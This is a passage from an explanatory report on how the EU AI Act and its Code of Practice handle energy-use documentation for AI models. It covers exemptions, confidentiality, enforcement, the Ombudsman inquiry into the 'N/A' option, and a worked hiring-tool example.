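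Many open-source models are exempt as well. The exemption in Article 53(2) has several conditions:

- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model.
- The provider must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it.
- The model must not pose systemic risk.

The Commission reads these conditions strictly. A research-only licence does not qualify, and neither does one that requires large users to obtain separate permission. The provider may not make money from access to the model, for example by hosting it exclusively on a website that shows paid advertisements, but it may sell optional support.

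The information that providers of open models must publish does not cover energy consumption, as Alder and colleagues point out, so the transparency that justifies the exemption does not extend to energy. Nobody can tell from the downloaded parameters how long the training ran or on what hardware. An exempt model may therefore have no energy record, not even a confidential one. The exemption does not cover the largest training runs, because it excludes models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk at 10^25 operations, which corresponds to roughly 5.7 GWh at Llama 3.1's ratio of energy to computation.

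Llama 3.1 405B is not exempt, although people often call it open source. Its training took almost four times the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. Its licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a type of condition the guidelines expressly disallow for exempt models.

Companies that adapt someone else's model usually have no energy figure to record. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used for the original model, and even then they document only the adaptation. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this threshold. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the computation corresponds to about 7 GWh, so a company adapting it could in principle use more electricity than many providers use for a whole model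 without having to record it.

*Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Being allowed to estimate energy use matters most for these older models, because their developers may never have kept meter readings. A provider that withdraws an old model before the deadline may never have to record that model's energy use.

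### Who can see the figure

The Act names the AI Office and national authorities as recipients of the technical documentation. Business customers receive separate information, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and training data. The list does not include energy use or the computation used in training. A software firm that wants to compare the energy use of two language models has to ask the providers, who can usually refuse unless a contract obliges them to answer.

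The Code's form makes finer distinctions, with different levels of detail for different readers:

| Entry in the Code's form | AI Office | National authorities | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation for a sample inference task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Days, and days per type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | No |
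| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Hardware required to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The AI Office can therefore repeat both calculations above and compare the results with the provider's energy figure, although the form allows the provider to round chip-days to one significant figure. A national authority cannot repeat them, and if it knows only that training took on the order of 10^25 operations, its own estimate could be several times too high or too low. The hardware information that Alder and colleagues' reading depends on goes only to customers.

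Under the Code, national authorities must go through the AI Office to get information and show that it is strictly necessary for their tasks, such as checking a high-risk system that one company built on another's model. An energy figure would rarely meet that test, because the rules for high-risk systems neither limit energy use nor require it to be documented.

*Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary. Once they have the file, they must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it. The deletion rule makes it difficult for the AI Office to keep a long-term record of models' energy consumption, even for its own use.

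A competitor who knew the energy figure and the type of chip could use the formula in reverse to estimate how much computation went into training a model. In the Llama example, the estimate would be within about 15% of the true value. Alder and colleagues argue that an aggregate figure at server level reveals no trade secrets, but this overlooks companies that keep their training computation secret. Meta, however, published both figures voluntarily.

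No provision requires anyone to publish the energy entry. Paragraph 1(d) of the same article requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, so the lawmakers chose not to do the same for energy. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of their documentation, though it does require them to publish contact details through which the AI Office and business customers can request information. Customers can ask for more than the entries meant for them, but only for what they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act themselves, and they would rarely need an energy figure for either purpose.

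### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that ignore the duty. The process normally starts with a request for the file. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. White & Case warn that the AI Office can demand energy documentation "with no prior notice". This is true in that the provider gets no warning before the request, but it has until the deadline to answer.

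Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to keep an energy entry, or supplies one that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a worldwide turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. A missing energy entry is unlikely to attract a fine near the maximum, because the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate.

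The negligence requirement also limits what the Commission can do about poor estimates. The Commission could easily fault a provider that entered 7.5 GWh for Llama 3.1 because it ignored utilisation, since any engineer in the field knows that chips do not run at top speed. It would find it much harder to fault a provider that counted the energy used by its chips but not its servers while there is no official method.

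A separate law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets out the procedure for fines. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the power to fine did. The Commission can investigate before it opens formal proceedings. It then sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see the documents the findings rely on, with other companies' business secrets blacked out. A small group of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full versions under strict terms.

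The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the five years begin when it stops, which would presumably apply to a provider that never recorded an energy figure. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, which a missing energy figure seems very unlikely to create.

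Business customers can complain to the Commission about a model provider. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the customer can comment before the Commission closes them without imposing a fine. The right to complain is of little use for the energy entry, because customers do not normally see the entry and so cannot tell whether it is missing or wrong.

No request or case about an energy entry is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that there has been none, because Article 91 does not require the Commission to announce its requests. The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers where those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which explains what would change in August 2026. The explanation focuses on systemic risks and does not mention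 energy. Unless a dialogue covers energy, the AI Office may well never read the figure in a provider's file.

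## The dispute over missing energy data in the Code of Practice

A provider that follows the Code of Practice may enter "N/A" for the energy used to train a model if it lacks critical information from a supplier, but Annex XI of the AI Act has no such exception. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, objected to the exemption in July 2025 and later took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman closed the resulting inquiry in October 2026.

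### What signatories agree to record

The Code is partly a stopgap. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes it as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies write the technical standards. Independent experts drafted it with comments from industry, civil society and academics, and signing is voluntary. In summer 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still meet Article 53 and show the Commission that they do so by other adequate means.

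The energy entries are in a separate chapter by Oliver and Bommasani, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*. Its signatories promise to have documented "at least all the information" in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the market. They can use another layout with the same content. They also have to update the record when something relevant changes, check its quality, and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release.

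Four entries in the form concern energy:

| Entry | What the signatory records | Unit and precision | If information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | A measured or estimated amount | Megawatt-hours, at least two significant figures | May enter "N/A" |
| Method for the training figure | How it measured or estimated the amount | Text, about 100 words | Should state the type of information it lacks |
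| Computation used for inference | The amount for a sample task | Floating-point operations, at least two significant figures | No exception |
| Method for the inference figure | The task and the hardware, such as 64 Nvidia A100 chips | Text | No exception |

Only the AI Office and national authorities can receive these entries, and only on request.

### When a signatory may enter "N/A"

The exemption applies when the energy used for training "cannot be estimated" because of a "lack of critical information from a compute or hardware provider". A compute provider is usually a cloud company that rents out chips, and a hardware provider makes chips or servers. The AI Act does not cover cloud companies in their role as compute providers, so they can refuse to give developers their meter readings without breaking it.

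The exemption covers only the figure for training energy. A signatory that uses it must still document the computation used for training and for inference, and the number of days each type of chip ran. The Green Software Foundation, an industry-backed non-profit, calls the exemption a loophole and overstates its scope by describing it as an exemption from energy disclosure.

The exemption is hard to justify because a signatory that has filled in the rest of the form already has what it needs for a rough estimate of energy consumption. Right below the exemption, the form repeats Annex XI's permission to estimate consumption from computing resources.

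The form's own sample entry shows how little work this takes. It gives 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 days on H100 chips. In their usual server versions, Nvidia rates these chips at 400 and 700 watts:

- A100: 400,000 days × 24 hours × 0.4 kilowatts = 3.84 gigawatt-hours
- H100: 200,000 days × 24 hours × 0.7 kilowatts = 3.36 gigawatt-hours

The chips therefore used about 7.2 gigawatt-hours at full rated power. The chip-days figure is rounded, so the exact number could put the total between 5.9 and 8.5 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and the rest of the server. This estimate is crude but would be acceptable under the annex.

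In some cases, a developer would struggle to estimate its energy use. If it rented chips that a cloud company had designed for itself, without a published power rating, it would know the chip-days but not the watts. It would have to use the efficiency of a comparable chip, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A developer that bought training as a finished service might never learn how many chips ran, but then it couldn't fill in the chip-days either, and the form has no "N/A" option for those.

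The form doesn't make clear how strictly to interpret "cannot be estimated". Under a strict interpretation, the exemption applies to almost no one and does little harm, but a loose one would cover any developer whose cloud provider won't share meter readings, including many companies that rent their computing power. The loose interpretation would also contradict Annex XI, which allows estimates when such readings are missing. The form also doesn't require the signatory to have asked the supplier for the data, or rule out the exemption when the supplier belongs to the same corporate group.

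The best argument for the exemption is that reporting no figure is better than inventing one. An official may trust a figure such as "7,200 MWh" more than it deserves, and signatories promise to check the quality of what they document. However, the method box exists so that providers can explain how uncertain their figures are. The AI Office would learn more from a range with an explanation than from "N/A", and giving a range would be just as honest.

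### Lagodinsky's argument

*EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the first criticism on 29 July 2025, about three weeks after the Code came out. Lagodinsky, who had followed the AI Act throughout the legislative process, said that the exemption violated the Act and urged the Commission to fix this in the upcoming adequacy assessment. In that assessment, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, decide whether the Code is good enough for companies to rely on. They judged it adequate on 1 August, the day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

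Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudsman, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 30 October in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*. In the complaint, Lagodinsky argues that the exemption conflicts with the binding text of the law and makes the transparency obligations unenforceable.

The first half of that argument is strong. A voluntary code cannot change a binding law, and Article 53(6) of the Act already lets the Commission amend Annex XI by delegated act in light of technological developments. If some providers could not produce a figure, the Commission could have written an exception into the annex, and Parliament and the Council would have had a chance to object. The permission to estimate strengthens the argument because it shows that lawmakers had considered missing data and chosen a different solution.

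The claim about enforcement is overstated. The Code cannot suspend Article 53, so the duty is as legally enforceable as it was before the Code. The AI Office can ask a signatory that entered "N/A" for an estimate.

Lagodinsky's argument is stronger in practice. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and a signatory that enters "N/A" under the form's conditions is following it. The AI Office's usual check is not designed to find a breach in such a case, so the Office would have to look for one separately.

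It is hard to say how much data is missing because of the exemption, since the files are confidential and outsiders cannot count the "N/A" entries. Google and Microsoft run their own data centres, so they could hardly claim to lack information about them. The exemption is more useful to developers that rent theirs, and some of those train very large models.

### Can the Commission judge only the whole Code?

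Before going to the Ombudsman, Lagodinsky asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that its role was limited to deciding whether the Code as a whole was adequate.

This is a fair answer to the request to amend the Code, because companies signed a particular text and the Commission can't rewrite their commitments for them. The timing also supports the Commission's position. If it could only accept or reject the Code, rejecting it over one box would have left companies without guidance on copyright, safety and the Code's other subjects a day before their duties began.

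The answer is a much weaker reason for having no view on the energy box. Article 56 of the Act, as it stood in 2025, required the AI Office and the Board to assess whether the codes "cover the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". That assessment requires going through each obligation, and the energy entry is among them. The Commission could also have called the Code adequate overall and added that "N/A" does not satisfy Annex XI when the provider knows its chip-hours.

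The Commission also had ways to address missing energy data without changing the Code. It could have added a paragraph on the issue to its July 2025 guidelines, or adopted a binding measurement method with default values for developers whose suppliers do not provide the data.

Lagodinsky also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. This fits poorly with the rest of the complaint, because approving the Code as it stood would also have given the exemption general validity, and companies that had never signed could have tried to use it. The suggestion would help only if the exemption were removed first. An implementing act also cannot override the regulation it implements, so a court might have struck down the exemption.

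### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry (case 3162/2025/MIK) on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's *What's new* listed the case on 24 February under the title "How the European Commission assessed energy consumption provisions of the Code of Practice". An Ombudsman examines how an institution behaved, so the inquiry was about the Commission's assessment, not any company's energy use.

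Anjinho put three matters to the Commission and asked for a first meeting by 20 March:

- It was to address the specific concerns about the energy requirements.
- It was to clarify its position that it had no power to assess individual elements of the Code.
- It was to give the reasoning it would apply when deciding whether to approve the Code by implementing act.

The second request addressed the weakest part of the Commission's answer. The Digital Omnibus abolished the power that the third request concerned while the inquiry was still open, so that request no longer had a practical purpose.

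In The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, Anjinho listed the energy case as one of three ongoing inquiries into AI and the EU administration. Another concerned transparency and accountability in the Commission's work on AI standards. The Code is necessary because those standards are not in place.

Anjinho closed the energy inquiry in October. The European Ombudsman's announcement of 8 October, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), indicates that she wanted the Commission to do more to achieve what the Act intends for energy data. "Encourages" fits a suggestion for improvement better than a finding of maladministration, the Ombudsman's term for an institution's failure to act properly, but this is a guess from one word. The closure should therefore not be cited as proof either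 that the Commission broke the rules or that the exemption is lawful.

The Ombudsman's powers over EU institutions are mostly procedural. The Commission must provide the information she needs for an inquiry, and if she finds maladministration, it has three months to respond. She can then report to the European Parliament. She cannot annul the adequacy assessment, order the Commission to change its guidelines, or remove anything from the Code. She also has no authority over AI companies, and her interpretation of Annex XI does not bind courts.

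A case that closed in May 2026 shows the limits of complaining to the Ombudsman. The case, which took about twenty months, concerned the Commission's refusal to disclose in full a risk assessment by the social network X. Anjinho confirmed an earlier finding of maladministration and criticised the Commission for presuming that the whole report was confidential, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. She had to confirm the finding, which suggests that the first one had not changed the Commission's mind.

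According to the European Ombudsman's own figures, institutions in 2025 followed 89% of the proposals for a solution that it made during inquiries and 78% of the suggestions it made at the end. The 78% figure probably slightly overstates the chance of cooperation in this case, because many suggestions ask for something simple, such as a clearer letter or a faster reply, while better energy data would require a new measurement method, new guidance or a revised form. The Commission is already studying methods, so it could present work it had planned anyway as its response.

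### What a provider risks by entering "N/A"

A provider's legal risk comes from Article 53 and depends heavily on what the provider knew. The closure neither makes a provider's file unlawful nor protects it.

A signatory has the weakest case if it knew its chip-hours but entered "N/A" because its cloud company withheld the meter readings. It could have estimated its energy use, so it arguably fails both the form's condition and Annex XI. A signatory that lacked the power rating of its chips has a better case, particularly if it recorded what was missing and whom it had asked. A company that never signed the transparency chapter cannot rely on the exemption.

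Even the first signatory would have a decent defence against a fine. The Commission would have to explain why the signatory was negligent to follow a form that the Commission had found adequate. It must also take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the fine. The defence is weaker against the duty itself, because EU courts do not generally let companies rely on official assurances that contradict a clear provision of the law, and the Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

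The AI Office is therefore much more likely to request an estimate than to impose a fine. Signatories have promised to give the Office any additional information it needs for its tasks, and the chip-days in the file would let officials estimate the energy use themselves. A provider that refused the request, or falsely claimed to have no records, would be in far more serious trouble than one that had misread the form.

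Officials could learn of a false "N/A" from an employee. An engineer who ran the training job, for example, would know whether the company had the chip-hours data. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes an anonymous whistleblower tool alongside two complaint channels. Signatories keep old versions of the file for ten years, so the original entry would still be available to check.

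A provider can remove most of this risk cheaply by replacing "N/A" with an estimate and a note on its uncertainty.

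## What a high-risk hiring tool's provider and user must record

Sellers and users of products built on another company's language model must keep their own records under the Act. Suppose a software company sells a tool that uses another firm's language model to read CVs and rank applicants, and an employer that receives 10,000 applications a year uses it. The tool is high-risk because hiring is on the Annex III list, so the software company, as its provider, and the employer, as its deployer, will both have duties from December 2027.

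The tool uses little electricity. If the model reads and writes about 2,500 tokens for each CV, the employer's applications come to 25 million tokens a year. The chips running a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use roughly 10 to 80 kilowatt-hours to process them, depending on how efficiently the chips work. A European household uses about as much in one to eight days.

### The provider's technical file

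Article 11 requires the software company to write technical documentation before it sells the tool. *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain. The entry closest to energy use is "the computational resources used to develop, train, test and validate the AI system". The company must also describe the hardware on which the tool is meant to run. *Annex IV* does not require figures for kilowatt-hours, water or emissions, since the negotiators dropped the energy entry that Parliament had wanted.

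Alder and colleagues point out that anyone comparing the energy use of high-risk systems has to estimate it from the computing resources. For this tool, the estimate could miss almost all the energy used if it covers only the company's adaptation of the language model and not the model's original training. If the company adapted the model with 200 hours of computation on a single H100 chip, the adaptation would use 140 kilowatt-hours at the chip's rated 700 watts. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, or around 150,000 times as much.

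Annex IV is more naturally read as not requiring the company to count the computation used to train the model. It deals with other companies' pre-trained systems in a separate point, which covers only how the provider used, integrated or modified them. The company is also unlikely to know how much computation the model firm used. One could argue that the model's training still counts as part of developing the tool, because the tool can't work without the model. But a provider that entered only its own 200 chip-hours would run little risk.

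Annex IV doesn't specify a unit for computing resources. A provider could write "200 H100 hours", which allows an energy estimate, or "a rented cloud server for two weeks", which hardly allows one. Smaller companies may use a simplified form that the Commission has to provide. The form must still cover the elements of Annex IV but may require less detail.

Providers of hiring tools normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outsider has to read the file before the tool goes on sale, though a national authority can ask for it later. In *The Missing Climate Dimension in the EU AI Act*, a 2025 journal article, Staigvilas criticises the assessment for leaving out energy consumption, water use and emissions. This criticism is accurate for hiring tools. He also writes that the Act imposes no duty of "energy transparency" on AI providers at all. That is an overstatement unless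 transparency means publication, because the model firm must still record an energy figure for the authorities.

### The instructions for use

The tool also comes with instructions for the employer, which under the European Commission's *Article 13* must state "the computational and hardware resources needed", the system's expected lifetime and any necessary maintenance. Le Goff describes the Act's documentation duties as focused narrowly on computing resources during development. The instructions are a partial exception because they cover the hardware that runs the finished tool, though they give hardware specifications rather than measured consumption.

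How useful the specification is depends on where the tool runs. If the employer installs it on its own premises, the instructions might specify a server with eight H100 chips. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts at peak, so the employer could estimate its energy use by multiplying that figure by the hours of use, or measure it with a meter. If the employer uses the tool through a website, the energy-intensive hardware is in a data centre the employer never sees, and the instructions could truthfully list only a browser and an internet connection.

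Unlike the technical file, the instructions for use are made public. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on AI law, explains that the Act requires high-risk systems to be registered in a publicly available database. The provider of a hiring tool must include the instructions in that registration. The line about hardware may therefore be the only public information about computing resources in this example.

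### Does risk management cover the environment?

The software company must also run a risk management system throughout the tool's life and describe it in the technical file. Article 9 requires the company to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", evaluate them, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The article does not mention the environment, and for a hiring tool the obvious risk is discrimination, such as ranking women lower for a technical job.

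There is an argument that it covers the environment anyway:

1. Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights.
2. Article 1, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, mentions environmental protection as one of the fundamental rights in the EU Charter.
3. Article 37 of the Charter deals with environmental protection.
4. A foreseeable risk to the environment is therefore a risk to a fundamental right, and the provider must assess it.

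Article 1 supports the second step by grouping environmental protection with the Charter's rights. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. That limit wouldn't necessarily defeat the argument, because a provider can reduce electricity use by choosing a smaller model.

The last step is the weak one. Article 37 is only a principle, so it gives nobody a right that a hiring tool could infringe. A court could use it to interpret an unclear provision, but Article 9 isn't obviously unclear. Parliament's 2023 version listed the environment alongside fundamental rights, which would have been unnecessary if those rights already included it, and the final text left the environment out. A court would be reluctant to use interpretation to restore something the negotiators had removed.

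The Act's definition of a serious incident supports the same reading, because it lists breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights separately from serious harm to the environment. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 65* also describes the purpose of risk management as dealing with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, without adding the environment. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, use the same three terms, but they are weaker evidence because they only summarise the Act and do not change Article 1.

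Even if the argument succeeded, Article 9 would not require an energy figure, because it concerns the probability and severity of harm. The software company could write that the tool uses a few dozen kilowatt-hours per customer per year and that the environmental risk is negligible, and it would probably be right.

The Charter argument would matter more for a system that controls a water supply. If a failure could contaminate drinking water and make people ill, the provider must already assess that as a risk to health, regardless of the Charter. The argument therefore matters only for damage to nature that doesn't endanger people, such as a discharge that kills fish. The Charter gives a provider a decent reason to consider such damage voluntarily, but it is probably too weak a basis for a fine.

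### What the employer must record

The employer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must:

- use the tool according to the instructions, and monitor how it works
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
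- tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using the tool at the workplace
- tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them
- report serious incidents and cooperate with the authorities

None of these duties requires energy, water or emissions data. The logs are the most useful record for estimating energy use, because they may show how many CVs the tool processed. An employer that also knew the energy used per CV could calculate the total energy use, but nobody has to give it the per-CV figure.

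The employer must also suspend the tool if the employer has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. The EU's general law on market surveillance includes danger to the environment in its definition of risk. The AI Act uses that definition but restricts it to risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so high electricity use would not be a reason for suspension.

A private employer normally doesn't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a hiring tool. Article 27 of the AI Act requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council would therefore have to assess a hiring tool that a supermarket chain could use without an assessment.

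The council would have to describe how it intends to use the tool, how often and for how long, which groups of people it may affect, what harm they could suffer, who oversees it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The harms it must describe are all harms to people. It would send the results to the national authority. The frequency of use would help with estimating energy use, but the council doesn't have to make an estimate. Since the 2026 amendments, it can reuse parts of its data protection assessment, which wouldn't contain energy data either.

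*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, so national authorities may require more rigorous scrutiny of fundamental rights. It describes providers' duties, however, as fully harmonised. On that view, a country could put more questions to the council but couldn't add an energy entry to the software company's file. A question about the environment would run into the Charter problem again, because the extra scrutiny is meant to concern fundamental rights.

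The Act, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers' rights more strongly than the Act does when employers use AI. A union could use this to negotiate over how an employer monitors staff. An electricity figure is harder to see as a protection of workers' rights, but an employer could still agree to provide one.

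### Why the employer may not get the model's energy figure

An employer that wants to know its software's environmental footprint would first ask the software company. That company may not know, because Annex XII doesn't entitle it to energy data from the model's developer, and the authorities can't simply pass on the developer's figure.

The software company has one legal way to get what it needs from the model firm. Article 25(4), as amended by the European Parliament and Council in 2026, requires it to have a written agreement with the firm that specifies the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply fully with the Act. The amendments also added breaches of this duty to the infringements that can lead to fines. Suppliers of open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt.

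The agreement doesn't entitle the software company to the energy figure, because it has to cover only what the company needs for its own compliance, and a high-risk system's file contains no energy entry. If the broad reading of Annex IV were correct, the company could demand to know how much computation went into training the model and estimate the energy from that. Otherwise the model firm can refuse to disclose it. If the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk, the firm may have no figure to hand over.

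A large employer could fill the gap by contract, making energy data a condition of buying the tool, and the software company could pass the demand on to the model firm. A company with a few dozen staff would have little chance of getting either firm to change its terms.

The model firm's training figure would also be hard to use in answering the employer's question, because the employer would need to know its share of the 21.6 gigawatt-hours, which depends on how much everyone else uses the model. Energy per CV would be more useful, but the model firm doesn't have to record that, even for the authorities.

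Companies that run models on their own machines are better placed to measure energy use. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that the bank BNP Paribas uses to review language models before deployment. The dashboard runs public tests on a model and records the electricity each round of tests uses. Quériaux and colleagues compared it with six existing evaluation tools and found that none measured the energy of its own runs.

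This was possible because the bank hosts the models itself, so that no prompts have to go to an outside company. The figure covers only the tests, not the model's training or daily use, but the same kind of instrument could presumably measure daily use too. An employer that uses its hiring tool through a website has no server to install such an instrument on.

### When environmental harm is a serious incident

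The Act requires a report when a high-risk system causes serious environmental harm. It defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that ..." certain harms, as quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025). These include serious harm to property or the environment, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), which also notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined.

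An AI system that controls chlorine dosing at a waterworks might misread a sensor and release chlorine into a river, killing fish for several kilometres. Article 26 would require the waterworks to immediately inform the system's provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report the incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the harm, and at most 15 days after it or the waterworks learns of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone dies, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the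 cause.

The hiring tool's electricity use is a different matter, even when a fault increases it. For example, a software fault could make the tool rank the same CVs repeatedly over a 60-hour weekend on a server that draws 10 kilowatts, which would use 600 kilowatt-hours.

| | Chlorine spill at the waterworks | Hiring tool stuck in a loop | Hiring tool working normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Yes | Yes | No |
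| Environmental effect | Dead fish along the river | 600 kilowatt-hours, or 300 kg of CO2 at 500 grams per kilowatt-hour | 10–80 kilowatt-hours a year, or 5–40 kg of CO2 on the same grid |
| Damage traceable to the system | Yes | No, only a calculated share of emissions | No, only a calculated share of emissions |
| Report required | Yes | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

The rest of Article 73 makes little sense if ordinary electricity use counts as an incident. The deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a provider knows from the first day that its product uses electricity. The report goes to the country where the incident occurred, but greenhouse gases have effects everywhere. After the report, the provider has to take corrective action, but a tool that works as intended has no fault to correct. The best argument for reporting ordinary electricity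 use is that the definition says "incident or malfunctioning", so an incident need not be a malfunction, and that it covers harm caused "indirectly", which is how power stations' emissions harm the environment.

A thousand employers like the one in the example would together cause 5 to 40 tonnes of CO2 emissions a year on that grid, which is hardly "serious harm" from any one system. The reporting duty would also miss AI that does far more damage without malfunctioning. Alder and colleagues give the example of AI used in oil and gas exploration, which could lead to large emissions.

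The reporting duty is also limited to high-risk systems. The waterworks' system qualifies because Annex III lists safety components in the supply of water. The amended definition of a safety component refers to dangers to people or property, not to nature, so a system whose failure could kill fish but couldn't hurt anyone or damage property may fall outside both the high-risk rules and the reporting duty.

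The 2026 amendments narrowed the reporting duty further by moving machinery to a part of Annex I for which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 73 isn't one of them. If an AI safety component in a factory's pumping machinery caused the same spill, its provider would not have to report it under the AI Act, though other laws on industrial accidents might require a report. Where the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, it has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, not environmental harm.

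The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template in late September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* says the reporting duty applies from 2 August 2026, which is earlier than the rules for high-risk systems. In practice, the duty probably covers little so far, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk have also been delayed.

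### An ordinary chatbot

If the employer also puts a chatbot on its careers page to answer questions about vacancies and working hours, the chatbot isn't high-risk because it doesn't assess applicants. Its provider doesn't have to write an Annex IV file, state the hardware the chatbot needs, run a risk management system or report serious incidents.

Article 50 does apply. It requires the provider to design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some other uses. These duties protect people from being misled, and none of them concerns electricity or water.

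Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the delay to the high-risk rules didn't postpone the chatbot duties, and described disclosure to customers as a duty of deployers. Strictly speaking, the Act requires the provider to design a chatbot that identifies itself, but a bank that has a chatbot developed and offers it under its own name is also a provider.

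The chatbot's provider would have fewer records to keep than the hiring tool's, but the chatbot could easily use more electricity. If it handled a million messages a year at 500 tokens each, it would process 500 million tokens, 20 times as many as the hiring tool. With the same model and efficiency, it would use 20 times the energy.

If the employer's staff started pasting CVs into the chatbot and asking it to rank applicants, the employer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, because it had changed the chatbot's purpose. The employer would then need its own technical file, including the entry on computing resources. The chatbot's original provider would have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

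## The unfinished standards and methods for measuring AI's energy use

The Act does not settle how companies should calculate the figures in these files, but it includes four instruments that could help fill that gap. One is the delegated act, a supplementary rule that the Commission may adopt where a law empowers it to.

| Instrument | Who acts | By when | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards on resource performance (Article 40(2)) | The Commission requests them; European standards bodies write them | Request due "without undue delay" | Requests from 2023 and 2025, neither of which covers energy |
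| Delegated act on calculation methods (Article 53(5)) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No deadline | No act, but a study on methods |
| Codes of conduct on sustainability (Article 95) | Companies or their associations, with encouragement from the AI Office and member states | No deadline | Guidelines and checklists that a code could draw on |
| Review reports (Article 112) | The Commission | 2 August 2028, then every three or four years | Nothing yet |

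### What one server uses

An example with one server shows how much measured energy use depends on the method. Suppose the server has eight H100 chips and runs a language model for 16 hours a day, writing 25,000 answers an hour. It idles for the other eight hours. At full load, each chip draws 700 watts and the whole server draws about 10 kilowatts. The server draws 3 kilowatts when idle. The workload and the idle power are assumptions, and real servers often draw less than their peak.

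| What the provider counts | Calculation | Energy per day | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 8 × 0.7 kW × 16 hours | 90 kWh | 0.22 Wh |
| Whole server while working | 10 kW × 16 hours | 160 kWh | 0.40 Wh |
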